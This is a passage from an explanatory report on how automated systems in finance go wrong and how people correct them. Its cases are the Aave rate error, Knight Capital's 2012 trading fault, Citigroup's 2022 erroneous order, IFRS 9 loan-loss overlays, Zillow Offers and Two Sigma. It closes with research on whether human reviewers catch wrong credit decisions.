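- the right to co-sign changes to settings
- a public review of each new agent, asking what would happen if it sent the most extreme update that its limits allow
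- a similar review of the agents already running
- private access to the tests that Chaos Labs used

LlamaRisk had a commercial interest, since it was asking for more authority over a rival's work. But readers can check the technical part of its case using only the published numbers and simple arithmetic.

Chaos Labs planned a check much like the one LlamaRisk described, and a new way to choose a date that fits whatever rate the contract will accept. Chaos Labs left Aave within weeks. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* reports that the automated updates stopped after 8 April and that people would manage the stored rates by hand, which requires two signatures for each change. Under Chaos Labs' exit plan, Aave Labs and LlamaRisk would replace Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, an engineering firm that was also leaving, as the signers. LlamaRisk got the co-signing role it wanted,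 but it now also does much of the work that needs checking.

In May, token holders voted almost unanimously to renew LlamaRisk's contract, in an off-chain vote that precedes a binding one. Under the proposal, Aave would own the risk software, and a cryptographic identifier would let anyone confirm which version of the code ran. That would address the complaint about hidden code, although public code can still produce a bad setting. The proposal also includes automated validation of price caps, but it does not require every update to be simulated.

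### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings. The software at fault followed fixed rules.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones for the market. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the function that counted completed trades and signaled the router to stop, without retesting the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function.

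When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and $3.15 billion of bets against others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. But several systems fed that account, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, and it became slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

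Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running the old function too, which made the damage worse.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. At the average pace of the incident, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight did have software elsewhere that shut down certain trading strategies when their losses got too large. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices from test data. It fixed that system without considering whether other systems could make similar errors.

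### Citigroup's London desk, 2 May 2022

A Citigroup trader made the original mistake, and the bank's systems let part of it through. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, describes the sequence almost minute by minute.

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked a field that normally shows the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the software had replaced the price with −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader was expecting.

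At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the other 646 were soft. The warning about the order's total value read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

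After a few more rejections, $189 billion of sell orders reached a trading algorithm set to spread them over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended many of the individual orders as prices moved. It was a public holiday in Britain, and the team that normally watched for such problems had handed over to another desk, which did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the problem at 09:31.

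By then the trader had already cancelled the order, after seeing an unexpected position in another system at 09:07. The cancellation took several attempts and went through at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what the algorithm had received, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

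Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have stopped the whole order. The bank added it there 11 days after the incident.

Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The change may have been sensible at first, but the bank had no date or condition for reversing it.

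### Which controls act in time

Citigroup's trader had time to limit the damage largely because the algorithm was selling slowly. If it had tried to sell everything at once, cancelling after 14 minutes might have achieved little. At Aave and Knight, the software acted faster than people could diagnose the fault. In all three cases, the alerts could help only if someone read them, understood them and had the authority to act.

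Three kinds of control could have acted without waiting for a person:

| Control | Where it was missing | What it would have done | Cost if it stops something harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test before execution | Aave | Rejected the new settings | Old settings stay in force for longer |
| Hard limit | Citigroup | Cancelled the whole order | Trader must split a genuine order or get the limit raised |
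| Automatic halt | Knight | Stopped the router | Customers' orders wait |

A test before execution prevents damage only if it covers the actual conditions. Chaos Labs already had a simulation engine and said it had sent thousands of updates safely, but its tests had not covered a stored rate more than a year out of date. According to the PRA, Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. LlamaRisk's proposal to run each update on a copy of the live system is therefore stronger than a promise of more testing.

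Hard limits work best when errors are much larger than anything legitimate. New York's $4 billion limit was about 70 times the order the London trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one entered. Such a limit would rarely block genuine business. But a limit can do harm if the system carries out only part of an instruction, as Aave's system did. Refusing the entire update would have been safer than accepting the new date with the wrong rate.

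Automatic halts are harder to set. Knight's account collected positions from several sources, so a $2 million limit might often have stopped trading unnecessarily. A $200 million limit would have left far more room and, at the average pace, still stopped the router in under a minute and a half. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $14 million instead of $460 million.

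False halts can also do harm, which is presumably why Citigroup loosened its 5% threshold when ordinary price swings became larger. On Aave, that harm could be severe. After the March error, a forum member suggested pausing liquidations whenever the rate dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price. A pause during a genuine fall would also put lenders at risk. If wstETH lost 10% against ether, the collateral in the example above would be worth 110.5 ether against a debt of 115, and the lenders could lose 4.5 ether that an earlier liquidation would have saved.

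The emergency limit on borrowing wstETH could itself disrupt users. *Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime*, a proposal from ACI, a group active in Aave's governance, sought to restore the old limits partly for that reason. A later LlamaRisk proposal still lists both limits at one token, though it's unclear whether they had stayed there since March or someone had lowered them again.

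Requiring a second person's approval slows changes down, and it catches errors only if that person checks the changes. Chaos Labs said its software had been making hundreds of changes a month across more than 250 markets. Someone asked to approve that many would probably start clicking through them, as the trader in London did with the warnings. A second approver would be more useful if they saw simulation results and handled only the changes that failed.

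Manual correction, refunds and fines repair damage after the event, and refunds depend on knowing who lost what. On Aave, the blockchain recorded every liquidation, so each borrower's loss could be calculated within a day. The SEC found that Knight's unwanted orders had moved prices for other investors, giving some a worse deal and others a better one. Calculating what each investor was owed would have required estimating the price of every affected share without those orders.

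## When people adjust a model by hand, do the results improve?

At Aave, Knight and Citigroup, staff had minutes to contain an error. Adjusting a whole portfolio is slower and more deliberate. Staff decide that a model is wrong and change its output for thousands of loans or homes, sometimes for years. The coronavirus pandemic forced many banks to do this at the same time.

### Models in the pandemic

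In early 2020, lenders had models fitted to years in which people who lost their jobs often missed loan payments. Lockdowns then put millions out of work within weeks, but governments replaced part of their wages and many lenders let customers postpone payments. A model that relied on the unemployment rate would tend to forecast too many defaults. One based on recent repayment could forecast too few, because customers who had postponed payments might look up to date even if they couldn't afford the loan.

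Lenders couldn't recalibrate their models yet, because the outcomes would take months to arrive and the payment holidays delayed them further. Until the outcomes arrived, lenders had to use either a model they had good reason to distrust or somebody's judgement.

Fraud models flag payments that are unusual for the customer, and when shops closed, many genuine payments became unusual. Someone who began buying groceries online every week could look like a thief using a stolen card number. But a bank can ask the customer the same day whether a payment was genuine, so it can collect new data and refit a fraud model much sooner than a credit model.

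### How an overlay changes expected losses

Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard in force since 2018, banks set money aside for loan losses before they happen. In simplified form, the expected loss is the chance of default, multiplied by the share of the loan that the bank would lose, multiplied by the amount lent. Suppose a bank has lent £100 million, with a 3% chance of default and a 40% loss on each default:

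- the model gives 0.03 × 0.40 × £100 million = £1.2 million
- if staff raise the chance of default to 4.5%, the result is £1.8 million
- the overlay is the difference, £0.6 million

Staff can also adjust other parts of the calculation. *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), a paper by the consultancy d-fine, lists the economic scenarios and their weights, the default probabilities for particular industries, and the judgement that a whole group of loans has become significantly riskier. This judgement can have the largest effect, because a bank provides for losses over the next 12 months on an ordinary loan, but must provide for losses over the loan's whole remaining life once the risk has risen significantly. If the loans above have three years left and a 3% chance of default in each year, the chance of default over their life is 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. The provision rises to about £3.5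 million (ignoring repayments and discounting), even though the annual chance of default is still 3%.

### How much banks rely on overlays

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, warned in May 2023 that a significant minority of banks were not capturing emerging risks in their provisions at all. Other banks claimed that their existing models already captured these risks. The ECB rejected this claim because those models dated from before 2018 and couldn't distinguish how a new shock would affect different industries.

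That objection is about separation as well as calibration. Suppose half of the £100 million went to firms that use a lot of energy, and an energy shock doubles their chance of default to 6% while the other half stays at 3%. A bank that raises every borrower to 4.5% gets the right total of £1.8 million. But if it also uses 4.5% to set interest rates, it will charge the energy users too little and everyone else too much.

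The ECB reviewed the same banks again in 2024, using figures from the end of 2023, and published the results as *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). According to Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2024*, the review covered how banks used and calculated adjustments and who governed the process. KPMG (2024) reported progress in some areas but said many banks still made too little extra provision for new risks, or none.

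At an industry event in Luxembourg in late 2024, a speaker said the ECB had seen overlays contribute anywhere from zero to 70% of the coverage ratio, which is provisions as a share of loans (Delano, *asset quality risks contained*). At 70%, judgement would add £2.8 million to the model's £1.2 million, and the bank would hold £4 million in provisions.

Another speaker at the event had noticed managers at some French banks using overlays to keep their provisions close to those of other banks. This is one person's impression, but if it's right, those overlays add no information about the borrowers. A bank whose model calculates a provision of £1.2 million may have safer customers than a rival with £1.8 million, and an overlay that closes the gap would hide that difference in risk.

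### Did the overlays turn out to be right?

Many banks released provisions in 2021, after the wave of defaults they had feared in 2020 didn't arrive. These releases don't show whether people had adjusted too far, because total provisions combine model output with manual overlays, and in 2020 the models were also reacting to terrible economic forecasts.

A provision is also an average over several possible futures. Suppose the bank thinks default rates of 3% and 6% are equally likely. Its best estimate is 4.5%, so it holds £1.8 million. If the rate turns out to be 3%, losses are £1.2 million and the overlay looks unnecessary. If it turns out to be 6%, losses are £2.4 million and the bank is £0.6 million short, even with the overlay. The bank's judgement was equally good in either case.

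A fair test would compare the forecasts with and without overlays against actual losses, across many portfolios and several years. As described earlier, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to report both versions, which would provide the data for this. The ECB's range of zero to 70% measures only how much banks relied on judgement, not whether the overlays improved the forecasts.

*Validating bank risk models under trade war stress*, a paper in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, tests an adjustment against outcomes. Models with tariff shocks added forecast significantly better than traditional ones on data not used to fit them. The paper also recommends conservative overlays, but the comparison supports adding a measured variable to a model, which is different from a manager raising the model's output by half.

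### How long an overlay should last

An overlay that was right at first can become wrong when the model is refitted to newer data. Suppose the bank multiplies its model's default estimates by 1.5, raising 3% to 4.5%. A year later, the data include the higher defaults, and the refitted model estimates 4.5% without the multiplier. If nobody removes the multiplier, the bank assumes 6.75% and sets aside £2.7 million, £0.9 million too much.

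The bank can avoid this by recording its best estimate and defining the overlay as the gap between that estimate and the model's. When the model's estimate rises to 4%, the overlay shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5, and at 4.5% it disappears. Someone still has to review the best estimate.

Overlays have outlasted the emergency. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, published a monitoring report, *IFRS 9 implementation by EU institutions*, in 2023. Management Solutions' summary of it, *EBA monitoring of IFRS 9 implementation*, reports that banks "continue to make extensive use of overlays." Some of these were newer than the pandemic overlays, because war in Ukraine, inflation and higher interest rates had given banks new reasons to adjust. According to *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*, the EBA and the Bank of England both raised explicit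 concerns about the practice within a few weeks of each other in late 2023.

The pressure on banks has since grown. The ECB has made the treatment of new risks in provisions, including geopolitics, energy supply and supply chains, a priority for 2026 to 2028, according to d-fine, and has stressed that it will use its full legal powers. Supervisors want banks to account for risks with little history, but they also distrust large adjustments based on judgement. A bank can meet both demands if it can explain each adjustment. A bank that simply removes its overlays to look disciplined would fail to account for the new risks.

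### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in April 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. It bought directly from owners, renovated the homes and resold them, aiming for many sales at a small margin. A small pricing error could therefore turn a profit into a loss.

Zillow's best-known model is the Zestimate, its published estimate of a home's value. Zillow Group's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2021 says that the company upgraded the Zestimate that year to use neural networks, which let it react more quickly to the market. The median error was 2.65% for homes already listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. For unlisted homes worth $400,000, half of the estimates would therefore be off by more than about $29,000. The errors in Zillow's purchase offers may have been smaller or larger, because the offers also drew on work by pricing analysts.

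A company can lose money this way even if its model is right on average. Suppose Zillow bids on 100 homes worth $400,000 each, offering $20,000 too much for half of them and $20,000 too little for the rest. If 60% of the owners with high offers accept and only 20% of those with low ones do, Zillow buys 30 overpriced homes and 10 underpriced ones, and overpays by an average of $10,000 per home. It also has to predict the resale price months ahead, which is harder than estimating today's value.

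### How staff adjustments overshot

Zillow Group explains the adjustments most clearly in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for the US Supreme Court to intervene in a shareholder suit against the company. Home prices had been rising at an unprecedented rate, and Zillow made adjustments so that it wouldn't offer sellers too little. When the rise slowed dramatically in the summer of 2021, the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark," and Zillow paid more for homes than it could later sell them for.

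Suppose prices are rising by 1.5% a month and Zillow expects to resell a home in four months. Adding 6% to a $400,000 valuation gives an offer of $424,000, which is about what the home should fetch on resale. If growth drops to 0.5% a month, the home will fetch only about $408,000. Unless somebody cuts the adjustment to 2%, Zillow loses about $16,000 on the home before paying for renovation or the sale.

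Jeremy Jaeger is the lead plaintiff in a class action for people who bought Zillow's shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. He alleges that Zillow launched "Project Ketchup" because it was falling behind its rivals and short of its target of 5,000 homes a month. Purchasing managers, he says, raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The judge summarised these allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that let the case proceed as a class action.

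| Question | Zillow's account | Plaintiffs' allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did staff raise the offers? | To keep up with fast-rising prices | To buy more homes and catch up with rivals |
| Why did purchases grow? | Better pricing models and strong demand | The increases that managers added |
| Why was there a renovation backlog? | Shortages of labour and supplies | Zillow cut the work and pay it offered contractors |

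The order decided only whether the shareholders could sue as a group, so the claims in the right-hand column remain allegations. Both sides accept that Zillow adjusted its prices by hand. Zillow's concession that the adjustments overshot deserves some weight because the company made it while fighting the suit, although it also chose the explanation for the adjustments that was most favourable to itself.

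A manager may have had both motives, because when prices are rising fast, an adjustment that corrects a slow model also wins more purchases. The motives would have led to different decisions only in the summer, when growth slowed. A manager who was correcting the model should then have cut the adjustment, while one who was trying to meet a purchase target had a reason to keep it. Comparing dated records of each adjustment with price growth and the shortfall in purchases could help distinguish the two motives, but a manager who noticed the slowdown late would look much like one who was trying to meet the target.

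### The write-down and the closure

On 18 October 2021, Zillow confirmed that it had stopped buying more homes for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog in renovations. On 2 November, it closed its home-buying business. Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to finish buying, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

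Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought. Because resales were slow, Zillow held more homes for longer while the market cooled. This backlog added to the losses from pricing errors, so the write-down alone doesn't show how much of the loss came from the adjustments.

In 2021, the segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax. Zillow Group reported that inventory losses in the fourth quarter were lower than it had expected, so its November forecast was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic.

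Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, attributed the closure to "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices." In the petition, the company's lawyers argued that its announcements that autumn hadn't revealed the manual adjustments, so the fall in its share price couldn't show how investors would have reacted to news of them. By their account, investors could read the company's explanation for the failure without learning that staff had been changing the prices.

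The courts didn't accept the argument as a reason to decertify the class. The Ninth Circuit upheld the lower court's decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action* quotes the appeal judges as saying that Zillow's earlier statements "may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired." The U.S. Supreme Court denied Zillow's petition on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

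Three weeks later, Zillow, which had denied fraud, agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action over failed real*). A court must still approve the settlement (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*). If it does, no trial will establish why managers raised the offers or by how much.

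Zillow itself should be able to find out what the adjustments did by comparing the model's original price, the adjusted offer and the eventual resale price for each home it bought. It may also learn something from offers that owners rejected, because many of those homes will have sold to someone else. A lender that refuses an applicant has no comparable outcome to check.

### Two Sigma's unguarded parameters

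The SEC (2025) announced settled charges in January 2025 against Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, two companies of Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades using computer models. Employees had recognised by March 2019 that staff could change some models' parameters without adequate control, but the firms left this weakness in place for about four years. During that time, a modeller changed parameters without permission, and the altered models continued trading for clients.

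Changing a parameter can reverse a trade even if the rest of the model stays the same. Suppose one forecast has a share rising by 2% and another has it falling by 1%. If the system gives them equal weight, the combined forecast is a rise of 0.5%, and it buys. If someone changes the weights to 20% and 80%, the combined forecast becomes a fall of 0.4%, and it sells. The two forecasts haven't changed, so inspecting them would not reveal why the trade reversed.

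Some clients did worse because of the changes, and Two Sigma repaid them $165 million while the SEC was investigating. Others did better, by more than $400 million according to press reports. The clients gained overall, but the total return isn't enough to judge the changes by, because a gain in one client's account doesn't compensate another client for a loss, and none of them had agreed to an unapproved experiment.

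The two companies agreed to pay penalties of $45 million each without admitting or denying the charges. In InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*, Two Sigma said it had reported the issue itself in 2023, promptly compensated the clients who lost money, and improved its procedures. The charges also included a breach of the SEC's rule protecting whistleblowers, which matters here because employees had known about the weakness for years and outsiders had little chance of discovering it without them.

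In September 2025, prosecutors charged the former modeller, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the indictment alleges that he acted to increase his own pay and that, when his employer uncovered the scheme, he made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. If these allegations are true, he could still alter the models after his employer had discovered the scheme.

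### Who should be able to change what

The simplest protection against what happened at Two Sigma is to separate the people who propose a parameter from those who can put it into use. A firm can store the approved values where modellers can't edit them and use software to compare them with the live values every day. If the approved weight is 50% and the live one is 20%, the software flags the difference. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the model or rely on the modeller's reputation.

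That check would not have stopped Zillow's adjustments if managers had approved them. In that case, the firm needs to ask what information the people making the change have that the model lacks. A credit analyst who learns that the government will pay furloughed workers has information that may not appear in repayment data for months, but a manager who is 1,000 homes short of a target has learned nothing new about what any home is worth. The person who approves an adjustment should therefore not be paid according to the volume it brings in.

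Approval also needs a record that someone else can test later. A useful record gives the old and new values, the date, who proposed and approved the change, the reason for it, and what evidence would show that the reason no longer holds. For an adjustment meant to track rising home prices, that evidence is the monthly growth rate. Outsiders had no such records when Upstart changed its calibration method.

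An expiry date helps, but it can fall at the wrong time. If a bank sets its recession overlay to lapse after 12 months, it may remove the extra provision just before the defaults arrive. Without a date, the overlay may stay in place after it is no longer needed, as Citigroup's loosened trading threshold did. A better rule sets a date on which someone must renew the adjustment or let it lapse, and requires an earlier decision if the data cross a set threshold. Zillow could have required a fresh decision whenever monthly price growth fell by half, which in the example above would have happened while the offers were still $16,000 too high.

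## Do human reviewers catch wrong decisions?

A human reviewer considers automated decisions one at a time and either lets each stand or overrides it, whereas Zillow's managers changed the prices of thousands of homes at once. Reviewers can reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, though banks and lawmakers often treat their review as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of some AI systems to protect people's rights.

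### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a lender's system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions. The review fixes 120 decisions but introduces 490 new errors, leaving 570 wrong decisions instead of 200. Accuracy falls from 98% to about 94%.

Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

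e × c > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently e > f / (c + f)

| Errors caught (c) | Correct decisions reversed (f) | Review helps if the system's error rate is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.6% |

If an automated system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches every error but also reverses 5% of the correct decisions will create more errors than they fix. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors reduces the total only if they reverse fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions.

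This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose each error caught saves the lender $5,000 on a bad loan, and each wrongful reversal turns away a borrower who would have brought in $500. The reviewer then saves the lender $600,000 and loses it $245,000 in business. The lender has a good reason to keep the reviewer, even though 490 creditworthy people don't get a loan.

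Sending only doubtful cases to the reviewer can change the result, because errors should be more common among them. Suppose the lender picks out 1,000 doubtful decisions:

| What the reviewer sees | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong | 120 | 490 | 570 |
| 1,000 doubtful ones, 120 of them wrong | 72 | 44 | 172 |
| 1,000 doubtful ones, only 60 of them wrong | 36 | 47 | 211 |
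| 1,000 doubtful ones, 120 of them wrong, but the reviewer reverses 10% of correct decisions | 72 | 88 | 216 |

So the method works only if the lender can tell which decisions are doubtful and the reviewer is not much less accurate on those than on others. The second condition may not hold, because a case that is hard for a model may also be hard for a person.

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that German banks commonly sort credit applications by colored signals. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Most of these systems use fixed if-then rules, not adaptive AI. One adviser said he had never expected certain customers on parental leave to get a mortgage, until a colleague told him to process their case manually.

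Analysts can miss a wrong decision when the system gives a clear signal. If a credit report includes someone else's debt, the signal may be a clear red, and no analyst will look at the file. A bank could find some of these errors by also sending its analysts a random sample of green and red cases.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and other researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct for a discriminatory system (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

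The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant borrowed 100 tokens (worth €4.30), invested them to get 300, and then chose how many to send back. On average, they sent back 108. In the hiring version, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes.

The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For lending, the generic model was 91.7% accurate and the fair one 84.5%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate test set.

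In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the people they chose had performed well.

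Participants made little use of the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. (A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues gives 55% as the overall rate at which people followed the advice, which is a broader claim.) They followed the fair models no more than the generic ones. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either kind of model, but the groups with advice earned no more than the group without it.

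The advice still changed who got chosen. Participants without advice favoured women, those advised by the fair models showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic models discriminated against women. A weak influence on each choice can have this effect if it is nearly always in the same direction. Participants without advice also favoured Germans. The fair models didn't reduce that bias, and participants advised by the generic models also discriminated against Italians.

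The experiment is good evidence that a human decision-maker doesn't cancel out a model's bias, even after a warning. It is much weaker evidence about whether a bank's reviewer would notice a wrong refusal. The participants chose between two people and had no finished decision to check or mistyped income to find. Because the researchers disclosed the bias, they didn't test whether anyone could detect a hidden one. The lending game also measured willingness to return money, while real borrowers often default because they can't pay.

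In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never found out whether their choices had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

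### Car loans: the algorithm did better

The two best-known field experiments in lending, which use real money, seem to disagree. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that was replacing its human underwriters. The lender assigned each application at random to a person or to the algorithm. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

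The algorithm was simple. An online appendix by Jansen and colleagues describes it as an equation with weights from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor relates to default. The human underwriters used the lender's guidelines to place each applicant in a risk tier and charged the rate for that tier.

| | Algorithm compared with underwriters |
| --- | --- |
| Profit on the money invested | 2.7 points higher (10.2% more than the underwriters' 26.4%) |
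| Chance of default | 1.6 points lower (6.8% less) |
| Interest rate | 0.44 points higher |

About 41% of the loans were still running when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the profit on those. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study, the algorithm's advantage was 2.5 points, so the estimates probably don't explain the result. The comparison only covers profit per loan, though. The lender's total profit also depends on how many customers it wins, and an algorithm that charges more may win fewer.

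Much of the gap appeared among loans just under a limit set by the lender. The lender restricted loans to risky borrowers above 125% of the car's value and charged more for them. Lenders compete for car loans in auctions, so an underwriter who wanted to win could offer a risky borrower a cheap loan just under the limit. Among loans just below 125%, the algorithm's had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years. The researchers see this as a conflict between the underwriters' interests and the lender's.

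Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. This weakens the case for sending the hardest loans to staff, but these underwriters worked without the algorithm and might have done better if they had seen its estimates first.

### Trade credit: discretion helped

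In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a setup closer to human review. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. From the end of November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. They were instructed to use it to apply their own expertise and private information.

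Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest. An amount counted as late if it was on time one month and up to 30 days overdue the next, which is much less serious than a loss. The chance of a debt going to a collection agency also fell more among suppliers with the slider.

The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. It made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for, but suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have accepted more risk to win sales.

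Suppliers without the slider could still depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The researchers also hadn't registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, so the result for obscure companies could partly reflect a choice made after seeing the data. One author sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Why the two results differ

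| | Car loans | Trade credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people did | Made the whole decision without the algorithm | Adjusted an algorithm's recommendation |
| What they knew | Mainly the facts in the application | Orders, conversations and past dealings with the customer |
| Outcome measured | Profit and default | Late payment over two months |

The most important difference is probably what people knew. A car underwriter mostly saw the same facts as the algorithm and had to weigh them by hand, a task that a regression does well. A supplier might know something the algorithm didn't, such as that a customer had just won a big contract. Costello and colleagues found that suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most, which suggests that they were using their own information at least some of the time.

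In both studies, people took on worse risks where they were competing for business. A reviewer with private information and a sales target may therefore improve some decisions and worsen others.

A more recent study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), supports both explanations. It examined a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and lets loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more profit when decisions drew on "soft" information (knowledge that doesn't fit neatly into a database) and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. *AI-assisted Lending*, a set of slides discussing the study, lists examples of soft information from the officers' written comments, including business prospects, family support and explanations of lawsuits.

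According to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the same company had used only people from 2016 to 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023. Simply comparing profits across the three periods would be misleading, because the pandemic and its aftermath also changed how small businesses repaid.

Reviewers can also be worth their pay even if they improve decisions only slightly. The World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) reported that loan officers in one study added just over $35 of profit per loan and earned about $11. The study compared them with a model fitted to the borrowers' actual repayments, data no lender could have had at the time. That makes the result more impressive, but models have improved since 2014.

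Whether people or automated systems make better lending decisions can also depend on the economy. Sarah Khoei asks why many lenders still rely on people when automation appears to be more profitable. One possible reason is that people cope better with events missing from a model's training data. Evidence from American car loans suggests that automated underwriting did better than human underwriting in stable times but worse after the pandemic began. This evidence comes from borrowers just above and just below the credit scores at which lenders tend to switch to automation, so it may not hold for borrowers far from those scores.

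### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite good reasons to doubt it. The Joint Research Centre's participants mostly distrusted algorithms instead, and so ignored advice that would have earned them more money. But people can still be influenced by a system they distrust, as the change in how these participants treated women shows.

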